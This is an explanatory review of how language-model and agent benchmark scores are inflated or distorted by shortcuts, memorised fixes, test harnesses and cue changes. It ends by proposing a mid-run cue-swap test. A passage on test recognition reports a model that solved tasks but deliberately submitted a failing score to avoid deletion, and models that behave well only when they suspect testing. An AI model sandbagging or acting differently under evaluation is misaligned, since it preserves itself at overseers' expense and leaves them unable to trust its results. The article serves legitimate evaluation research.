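A model can answer correctly without the question and without relying on a trace. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that inferred the missing question from the options and then answered it, which can take real knowledge of the subject. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks and found that the strongest reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the four options alone. Any correct answers these models gave without reconstructing the question would need another explanation.

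The same study also tested models on the questions without the answer options. The score gap between small models and larger ones from the same companies widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points. The options had evidently helped the small models more, so the multiple-choice scores understated how far they trailed the larger models.

Exam designers can use the check in *BenchMarker* (2026), which flags a question for review when at least two of three strong models can answer it from the options alone. A reviewer still has to decide whether the models used a flaw in the options or inferred the question from them.

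### Letters, brackets and a preference for yes

Even the labels on the options can affect a score. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, asked seven models questions about images, using 48 formats that differed only in whether the options had letters or numbers, the punctuation after each label, and the separator between options. Earlier work had found that models favour options in certain positions, so they also rotated the order to cancel this out.

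On one benchmark, switching the answer labels between lowercase letters in brackets and capitals with full stops moved the model LLaVA-OV between second-last and first place, a difference of nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is that software divides text into short chunks, called tokens, before a model reads it. In some formats, the bracket and the letter merge into one token, so the letter the model is supposed to give as its answer never appears by itself. In a separate test, the more recent GPT-5.2-mini was much steadier, scoring between 68% and 72% across the formats.

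A model that always says yes will get half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from statements about probability. If someone will probably attend a party, for instance, is it true that they might attend? Asking whether it is false reverses the right answer. The researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer was yes and on those where it was no, and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always said yes would score zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance on this stricter score, because most strongly preferred one answer.

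### Sentences without nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether models relied on memorised answers or on traces left by writers. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

Earlier research had shown that models could do surprisingly well on MNLI, a benchmark of this kind, after experimenters deleted all the nouns. Suppose the premise is "The museum opened a new wing" and the hypothesis is "The museum has never expanded". Without nouns, these become "The opened a new" and "The has never expanded". A person could hardly compare them, but "never" is still a clue that they contradict each other, because the people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often used such words to create contradictions. For another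 benchmark, ANLI, writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, so it contains fewer of these clues.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its above-chance performance a model kept:

share kept = (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance).

The experiment tested eight language models and older systems trained specifically for the task. Each question has three possible answers, so chance is 33.3%. Qwen3.8-27B scored about 89% on the original MNLI items and 68.5% without nouns. Its margin above chance fell from 55.6 to 35.2 percentage points, which means it kept 63% of that margin. Every system that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its margin on MNLI, but only between 14% and 29% on ANLI.

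With the nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of them. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. The figure rose to 49% when the experimenters corrected for the model's preference for that answer by subtracting each answer's average score across all items. They made this correction for every model whose answer scores were available.

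MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might have recognised its items even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text closely related to the one used for the OLMo 3 models. It contained 21% of MNLI's premises but over 70% of those in the first two parts of ANLI, where models did worse. The models also did no better on items whose premises were in the collection. However, the search could find only exact copies.

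Other tests for memorisation are easier to misread, because a model can sometimes guess a missing word without having memorised the question. Reddy and Karmakar hid a word in each exam question and asked models to supply it. They took the models' average success rate of 47% as a sign of memorisation. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on two-sentence items, Qwen3.8-27B recovered the word in 43–70% of them, mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 23–35% of them, with similar rates on ANLI and MNLI.

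To look for traces left by the question writers, the experimenters trained a simple program to guess the answer from the words of the hypothesis alone. It was right on 54% of MNLI items. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on the items this program could solve than on the rest, and removing the premise lowered it by 18 points less. When the experimenters kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the score fell more on the solvable items. Two other models showed the same pattern, but the commercial models mostly did not. Removing the nouns lowered GPT-4o's score more on the solvable items than on the rest.

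The most informative test used new items built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or with instructions to avoid MNLI's best-known traces. Volunteers checked the answers. The table shows the share of its above-chance performance that each tested model kept.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: traces avoided | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: traces avoided |
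|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

No model could have memorised these items, yet all eight kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style ones when the nouns were gone. Models did better on the items without traces when the damage removed the small words that carry the traces. This reversal in the last two columns also answers the objection about difficulty, because models should have done worse on the items without traces under both changes if those items were simply harder to solve from damaged text. However, the hypotheses without traces were longer, which may have left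 the models more nouns and verbs to work with.

The models scored between 93% and 98% on the undamaged new items without traces, so they could draw the inference when they had the whole text. When part of the text was missing, they could often guess the answer from a trace.

A model can answer from half the input for reasons other than traces. Given just the hypothesis, GPT-4o kept 26% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but 37% on ANLI, even though ANLI was designed to have fewer traces. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, five models kept 64–89% without the passages, probably because they had already learned the answers. That would be a shortcut in a test of reading, but biomedical knowledge is useful outside the benchmark, unlike knowledge of the MNLI writers' habits.

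### Results from 2026

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, did not follow the usual pattern. Without nouns, it kept nearly the same share on MNLI (43%) as on ANLI (38%). Reasoning may have made it less dependent on traces, but the study tested only one such model, on 400 items per benchmark, and the experimenters could not correct for any preference it had for particular answers.

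Other results suggest that the strongest models have become less sensitive to how a problem is presented. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open-weight models lost far more, and some fell to zero on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing on the checked kiwi-style questions, which fits this trend. But GPT-4o did equally well on them, so part of the apparent progress since 2024 comes from improvements in how the questions are altered.

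Some score drops remain large. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what a program would do, then changed the program's inputs. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99% to 80%, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano stayed at 97%. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 96% on ordinary science tasks but lost 31 points when the experimenters made one premise invalid.

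These alterations differ too much to give a single trend. Typing errors can garble information that a model needs, and noticing an invalid premise is a separate skill from solving a valid problem. When mathematics questions are given new numbers or presented differently, the best models' scores now mostly drop by a few points. A model that scores equally well on the original and altered questions evidently doesn't need memorised answers, although it may still have recalled them on the originals.

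## Agents given a different test setup or a different stated purpose

An agent evaluation gives a model a task that takes many steps, whereas an exam question usually needs one reply. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The model reads a description of the bug and replies with a command, such as one that lists the program's files. Software around the model runs the command and returns the output. The model then chooses another command, and so on until it submits a fix or reaches the step limit. Testers usually score only the final result.

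A model takes a test through a setup, often called a harness, made up of the prompts, tools and surrounding software. The setup determines what the model can do at each step and how much of its earlier work it can still see, so the same model can score differently on the same tasks under different setups. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considers the setup as important as the model's ability in determining scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

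SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report or request, called an issue, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the project's code as it was before the developers resolved it. After the agent changes the code, the testers run two sets of hidden tests. One set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the other checks that the agent has not broken anything else. Because the projects are public, a model's training data may include the developers' fix.

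### Naming a file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of such memories. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of the files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file the developers had changed. This is a forced-reliance test, because a model could succeed only by combining the issue's wording with what it already knew about the project.

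The table gives the average for the ten models, calculated from their individual results, and the score of OpenAI's o3. The last column leaves out the roughly one quarter of issues that mentioned a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | Average | o3 | Average without path clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% | 59% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 69% | 57% |
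| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 59% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 50% | 55% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised particular issues and had also become specially attuned to the 12 projects. The averages support the first claim better than the second. If the models were specially attuned to those projects, they should have done better on newer issues from them than on issues from the seven other projects, but they did about equally well on both. They probably knew all of these projects well, since a typical project in SWE-bench Verified has over 700 Python files and a guess at the file would almost never be right.

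The older issues may also have been easier. Human reviewers selected the issues in SWE-bench Verified partly for clear descriptions. That selection cannot explain much of the difference, because the models did nearly as well on the rest of SWE-bench, but the older issues could still have been easier for some other reason.

A second experiment is less open to this objection. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions the developers had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. There are usually many ways to write a working function, so close agreement with the developers' wording suggests memorization. Liang and colleagues measured the share of five-token sequences in a model's answer that also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 35% on SWE-bench Verified and 18% on newer issues from the same projects.

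Neither experiment shows what an agent relies on when it can read the code, because the agent might search the files without using what it remembers. To find out, a tester has to give agents the ordinary task with the familiar features removed.

### The same program under new names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the test setup in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, a class called QuerySet might appear to the agent as LedgerSuite everywhere, including in the issue. Software restored the original names in the agent's commands before running them, so the bug and the tests stayed the same.

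| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Files and functions renamed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | 42.3% |

Chen and colleagues tested the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its fall is not comparable with the others.

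Rewording the issue made little or no difference. Rewording can also remove information an agent needs, so testers have to check for this. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* used both a language model and a human engineer for this check. *RealSWE* (2026) rephrased issues to resemble the requests people make to coding agents, then had a language model rate how much of the information and intent survived.

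Renaming lowered the scores by six or seven points and made the agents take more steps. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 20 steps instead of 11, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 instead of 46. Both spent over 80% of the extra steps looking for the right code. On one issue from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, an agent had gone almost straight to the faulty file by searching for familiar terms. Under the new names, it took 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. The score for that task would not have shown that the agent had been relying on the names.

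The new names may also have made the code harder to understand. A programmer can roughly guess what a class called "QuerySet" holds, while "LedgerSuite" could mislead anyone. As a control, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved only 19 (17.3%) both with and without the changes. If the score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 with the changes, and chance could easily hide a drop of four or five tasks.

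The number of steps is better evidence. The changes added 76% to GPT-5.4-mini's steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks. If confusing names were the main problem, they should have slowed the model about as much on both. Chen and colleagues also found that the model did more extra work in older, widely used projects, which it was more likely to have seen in training. Familiarity with the original names therefore seems to have helped, although they ran this control on only one model.

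Whether this familiarity is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to represent. Knowing Django's names helps an agent fix Django, but it doesn't help a company whose code has never been public. People usually take SWE-bench scores as evidence about programming in general, and for that purpose the advantage of remembering those names is partly specific to the benchmark.

### SWE-bench's standing in 2026

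OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models that had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some fixes from memory. Chen and colleagues found signs of this on a larger scale by revealing issues to models a little at a time. Every model they tested this way produced some detail that was not in the prompt on more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

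The two faults can combine. One task required the agent to add an option named "edit_only", but that name did not appear in the issue. A good programmer could have solved the problem but failed by choosing another name, so remembering the name is practically the only way to pass a task like this. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had the option.

OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass these 82 without remembering the solution or getting lucky, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains could have come largely from better recall.

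Some evidence suggests that newer models depend less on remembered fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. It checked whether the model could complete distinctive snippets of a project's code, a sign that the model had trained on the project, and whether the fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. Excluding these tasks lowered leading agents' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. The reduction shrank from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025.

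This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that recent models can recite some fixes, because a model may remember a fix and also be able to work it out. But Wu and colleagues did not keep a random selection of tasks. Many had fixes that developers later removed or rewrote, and tasks with such fixes may be easier or harder than the rest.

OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

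### The same games with more memory

ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem of published answers by using unfamiliar puzzle games, some of which the organisers keep private. The player gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number people need. The games have no well-known names for a model to remember, but its score can still vary greatly with the test setup.

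OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official setup at the time. The model reasoned privately about the game before each move, and the software then deleted that reasoning. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software began deleting the oldest parts.

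When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, now reports scores from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models, and each model has to carry forward what it needs in visible notes. The adapted setup uses features that the developer designed for its models to keep their private reasoning and condense long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores for the same model at six reasoning-effort settings.

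| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score came from the adapted setup.

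Some observers see the gap as a sign that the models depend on their setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve the games, and that a generally capable system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. In a reply to OpenAI that The Decoder reported, ARC Prize also argued that a common setup allows fair comparisons between developers.

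OpenAI thinks the standard setup hides ability. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep that reasoning. Human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous move. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the two settings give the model any information about a game's rules, so it still has to discover them.

The scores in the table support OpenAI on one point. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, so it could clearly work out the games. Its main difficulty in the standard setup was probably retaining what it had worked out. This might also explain why it did worse there with low reasoning than with none. Without private reasoning, the model may have done more of its thinking in the notes, which the software kept.

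But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and the standard scores show that GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at it. The standard setup is in effect a removal test, and it shows that the model was using its stored reasoning and could not fully replace it with notes. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, as may also have been the case when Dubreuil and colleagues first confined rats trained without confinement. Training a model in the standard setup and then retesting it would show how much of the gap remained.

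The adapted score is a better guide for products that keep the model's reasoning, and the standard score is better for software that discards it.

### Changes while the agent is working

In these coding and game experiments, the testers set the conditions before the agent began. Olton and Samuelson changed the maze partway through, so their rats had to connect what they had done before the change with what they saw afterwards. A few recent agent benchmarks also change something partway through.

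*Gaia2* (2026), from Meta, places agents in a simulated set of everyday apps, such as email and shopping, where events happen whether or not the agent does anything. Suppose an agent is arranging a dinner for six when it gets a message that two guests have cancelled. The agent has to notice the message and change the booking, perhaps before a deadline. An earlier report on the project, *ARE* (2025), describes 1,120 scenarios, including some in which other agents take the place of the apps. Software checks each of the agent's actions that changes something. *Gaia2* reports trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness.

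Events like these change what the agent ought to do. If it fails, it may have missed the message, run out of time or been unable to make a new plan. The equivalent in Olton and Samuelson's experiment would be moving the food instead of the arms. Such a test can show whether an agent adapts to new information, which matters in real use, but it can't show whether the agent's earlier success depended on a superficial cue.

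An agent's tools can change while its task stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studied the kind of changes that developers make when they update a tool. The experimenters renamed the fields that an agent has to fill in, left outdated names in the instructions and added irrelevant tools. With these changes, the small model Qwen3.5-9B was right 58.0% of the time on one benchmark and 71.7% on another. When separate software repaired the model's requests, without retraining the model, the figures rose to 80.5% and 81.3%. Many of the failed requests were therefore close enough to correct for software to repair them.

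The outdated names create a small conflict test, since the model could follow either the old example or the new list of fields. But a misleading example would also make the task harder for a human programmer. The changes also represent updates that developers make after deploying an agent, not in the middle of a task, so the model had no earlier steps under the old names to reconcile with the new ones.

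*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes two more approaches. Bench2Robust adds failures to existing agent benchmarks, including some that make success impossible. Kraishan made tools return faulty results and found that agents were far less likely to flag plausible wrong values than explicit error messages. This helps show how carefully agents check their work, but plausible errors are harder for anyone to notice.

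None of these studies can separate dependence on a cue from the effect of added difficulty. That would require keeping the task equally hard after the change and giving some agents a sham change. Chen and colleagues came closest to exchanging the arms of a maze by keeping the bug and changing the names around it, but they made the change before the agent started.

### The same work for a different purpose

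Testers can also change only the stated reason for the work, keeping the task and tools the same. Suppose they give a model the same 100 coding tasks twice, in separate sessions, describing the work once as safety research and once as research on making AI more capable. The model completes 30 tasks under the first description and 50 under the second.

Extra difficulty could not explain such a gap, because the tasks would be identical. The model could evidently do more than it did under the safety description, so a tester who saw only that version would underestimate its ability. Chen and colleagues' renaming of the code was different because it removed something that had helped the agents find the bug. The stated purpose doesn't help with the coding under either label, so changing it would affect only whether the model used a skill it already had.

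As with the CoinRun agent, a low score alone cannot show whether a system lacks the skill or is doing something else with it.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it takes a prompt to be part of a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the numbers that Llama-3.3-70B computes internally as it reads a prompt. The probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts typical of real use, and they correctly classified existing safety tests. The information was therefore available inside the model, but this does not show that it affected the model's behavior.

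Some more recent models comment that they may be in a test. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, GPT-6 Astra did so in its written reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comments alone do not show that a model can tell tests from real work, because a model that made them everywhere would also make them in tests. Testers also need to know how often the model makes them in ordinary use.

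Testers also can't rely on counting how often models mention that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so the newer model recognised tests more often but mentioned this less often.

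Recognising a test can lower a model's score without any change in its ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks, recognises 90% of them as tests, and deliberately fails half of those it recognises. Its expected score is

80% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 44%.

If the testers make the tasks look more realistic, so that the model recognises only 10% of them, the expected score rises to 76%. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the realistic tasks were easier, or that the model had improved.

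Recognizing a test can also raise a score. In its reasoning on the Django task with the missing option name, GPT-5.2 recalled "edit_only" and decided to go ahead, then added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer working for a real user would have had no reason to prepare for hidden tests. GPT-5.2 still needed to remember the name, but expecting the tests may have given it a reason to use it.

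These cases do not show how often recognizing a test changes capability scores. Much of the concern is about safety tests, where a model looks safer than it is if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Transformer reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found its tests of GPT-6 Astra much less informative for this reason.

Testers could measure how recognizing a test affects a model's capability score by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test. A difference in scores between the two versions would show that recognition mattered for that model and those tasks. If the scores were the same, the testers would still have to check that the model had judged one version more realistic than the other.

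## A capability test whose surface features change mid-run

Testers can use the logic of the 1976 maze experiment to distinguish a model's dependence on a cue from the effect of added difficulty. They let a suspected cue point to the right answer for a while, then make it point to a wrong one and record whether the model's answers follow the cue.

### The procedure

Option length is a convenient cue to start with in a multiple-choice test because a tester can change it without changing the question. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) uses a question about the capital of France as an example. In one version, the correct option is "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", and the wrong options are bare names. In the other, Paris is a bare name and Berlin has a description. Neither description helps identify the capital.

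A mid-run test using this cue has five steps:

1. Choose a feature that may be a benchmark-local cue, such as being the longest of four options.
2. Begin the run with questions in which the right answer has that feature.
3. At a fixed point, give the feature to a wrong answer instead, leaving in everything a competent solver needs.
4. Continue a copy of the same run with a sham change.
5. Score every later answer by whether it is right and by whether it follows the cue, much as Dale and Innis scored their rats by place and by arm.

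The third step is the hardest to get right. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models which of four descriptions fitted a photograph, and varied the descriptions' lengths. The table shows the results for bird photographs, with species names left out of the descriptions.

| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the right option short | Only the right option long |
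|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

All three models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did best when the right option was the longest. But a longer description of a bird also mentions more of its features. Some of the drop when the right option was short may therefore come from lost information, since the models also did worse when all the options were short. Compared with their scores when all the options were short, lengthening the wrong options lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 22, but did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The description of Berlin avoids this problem because it is irrelevant to the question.

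### Cues from training and cues from the run

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested models on each question separately, so any preference for long options must have come from training. In a test whose surface features change mid-run, a model could also pick up that preference from the opening questions.

To tell these apart, the tester can add runs in which the longest option is right in only a quarter of the opening questions, as it would be by chance. If the model later chooses a long wrong option as often as in the main test, its preference for long options probably came from training. If it chooses one only after an opening in which the longest option was always right, it learned the cue during the run.

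A model needs some way to notice the pattern, such as the tester revealing the right answer after each question. Without that feedback, the model could learn the pattern only from questions it was able to answer or from its own earlier choices.

Whether a model learned a cue in training or picked it up during the run affects what the result implies about a benchmark. When a benchmark presents each question in a separate session, the model cannot pick up cues from earlier questions, so only cues learned in training can raise its score. In a long agent task, both kinds of cue can affect the score. Picking up a pattern during a run is also a useful skill, and one mistake just after the pattern ends is weak evidence of a problem.

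### Two tools that exchange names

For an agent, the name of a tool can be the cue. Suppose an office assistant has one tool called "search_mail" and another called "search_calendar". At first, each does what its name suggests. Partway through the run, the tools swap names but keep their functions, so the tool now called "search_calendar" searches the mail. The agent can read the tools' descriptions at every step, and they stay accurate.

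The tester then asks the agent to find a message. The agent will call "search_calendar" if it follows the tools' functions and "search_mail" if it follows their names. As in the exam version, the tester scores each call both by function and by name.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes an earlier swap of this kind in the programming language Python. The experimenters swapped the names of two built-in functions, "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays text. Models then had to prefer code that respected the swap over code that ignored it, and the larger models did worse. But the swap was written at the top of the code, so nothing changed mid-run. Results from 2023 are also a poor guide to current models.

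A mid-run change is fair only if the agent can still find the right tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes useful rules for this. The experimenters renamed the tools but kept their descriptions accurate, and limited every list to ten tools so that longer lists could not explain a drop in performance.

Swapped tool names are misleading as well as unfamiliar. To separate these effects, the tester can swap the names for some agents and, at the same point in the run, give others meaningless names such as "tool_a" and "tool_b". If agents cope with the meaningless names but not the swapped ones, the names' old meanings are misleading them, and the loss of helpful names is not the only problem.

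If the tester swaps the tool names without telling the agent, the agent's first call afterward may be a reasonable mistake, because its record of earlier calls still shows the old names. Getting calendar entries instead of messages should reveal the problem, so later calls are more informative. The tester should score the first call separately and use simulated tools, so that a wrong call cannot delete or send anything.

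### Copying a run at the moment of change

An evaluator can continue a model's run from the same point twice, once with the surface features changed and once without. Dale and Innis could not return a rat to the moment before the turn, so they had to compare trials in which the maze turned with other trials, in which the same rats had made different first choices.

To copy a run, the tester saves everything the model would have available at its next step: the questions, its own answers and any private reasoning that the test setup keeps. For an agent, the tester also saves the state of its files and simulated accounts. The tester then continues one copy with the real change and another with the sham change. Since both copies have the same history, a lucky start cannot explain a difference between them.

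Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, used this method with agents that scheduled meetings. Each agent had three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the names didn't indicate which one. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: the second group kept working, the first group worked again, or the third group worked for the first time.

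With no change, 86% of DeepSeek-v4-pro's calls to the three groups went to the one that worked. That share fell to 53% when the first group returned and 40% when the third took over. GPT-5.5 made only 52% of its calls to the working group even without a change, and 25% when the third group took over. It still completed 87% of the tasks when the third group took over, because it often called several groups in one turn. Its share of calls alone would have greatly understated its capability.

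Ye changed the right choice by changing which tools worked, whereas the mid-run test changes the cue but keeps the right choice the same. Copying works equally well for both kinds of change.

Two copies of a run can differ even if the tester treats them identically, because models choose their words partly at random. Setting this randomness to zero doesn't remove all the variation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

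A tester can measure the remaining variation by continuing some runs as two copies, each with a sham change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If one sham copy consistently does better than the other, something is wrong with the procedure.

### Other controls

The sham change should include any cue that accompanies the real one, such as a new heading or a reloaded list of tools.

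Even then, the real change may be more noticeable than the sham, so evaluators can make another copy of the test that changes a feature that never predicted the answer, such as the style of the question numbers. If this lowers the score as much as changing the option lengths does, distraction explains the drop better than dependence on length does.

The tester also has to decide how much to tell the model about the change. In a card-sorting task described in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), participants knew that the rule might change but not when or how. A tester could also give no warning, or explain the change completely. If a model fails without warning but succeeds with a full explanation, it has the necessary skill but didn't detect the change or didn't adjust to it.

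Instructions can greatly affect how Ye's agents perform. Ye told some of them to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. On a scale where 1 means calling only the working group after every change, the instructions raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The smaller mimo-v2.5 barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.15.

To match difficulty, both copies should have the same question and the same right answer, and differ only in which option has the irrelevant extra words. People can then answer both versions. If they find one harder, the extra words are probably less irrelevant than they seemed.

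### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester prepares 200 runs, each with its own questions. The correct option is the longest of four until question five, when the tester copies the run and applies a sham change to one copy and a real change to the other. The longest option is still correct after the sham change but wrong after the real one.

| | Right after the real change | Wrong after the real change | Total |
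|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the sham change | 112 | 44 | 156 |
| Wrong after the sham change | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The score is 78% after the sham change and 60% after the real one, a drop of 18 points. To work out how precise this is, the tester can follow Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and analyse the difference within each pair. A pair counts as 1 if the model was right only after the sham change, −1 if it was right only after the real change, and 0 otherwise. The average is (44 − 8)/200 = 0.18, and its standard error is

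√((52/200 − 0.18²)/200) ≈ 0.034.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The drop is therefore 18 points, give or take about 7.

If the same two scores had come from unrelated runs, the standard error would have been

√((0.78 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.40)/200) ≈ 0.045,

and the margin about 9 points. Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one copy is usually hard for the other.

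After the real change, the model chose the longest option in 60 of its 80 wrong answers. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the longest in only about 27. The model therefore seems to have chosen by length on some of the questions.

An even spread is only a rough baseline, though, because the option the tester lengthened may have been the most tempting one anyway. The tester can guard against this by varying which wrong option gets the extra words.

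### Lost help and misleading cues

The 18-point drop may combine two effects. The cue helped in the sham copy, but the real change removed that help and made the cue misleading.

A removal test separates these effects. The tester makes a third copy of each run, in which all four options in question five are equally long. Suppose the model gets 138 of these 200 right, or 69%. Then 9 points of the drop come from losing the cue's help and the other 9 from being misled. If the model had scored 78% with options of equal length, the whole drop would have come from being misled.

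A forced-reliance test shows whether the model can use length when it has no other cue. After the same opening, question five might ask for the capital of an invented country and offer four invented names, with the longest marked as correct. Knowledge of geography can't help here, so if the model picks the longest option much more than 25% of the time, length alone is enough to guide its choice.

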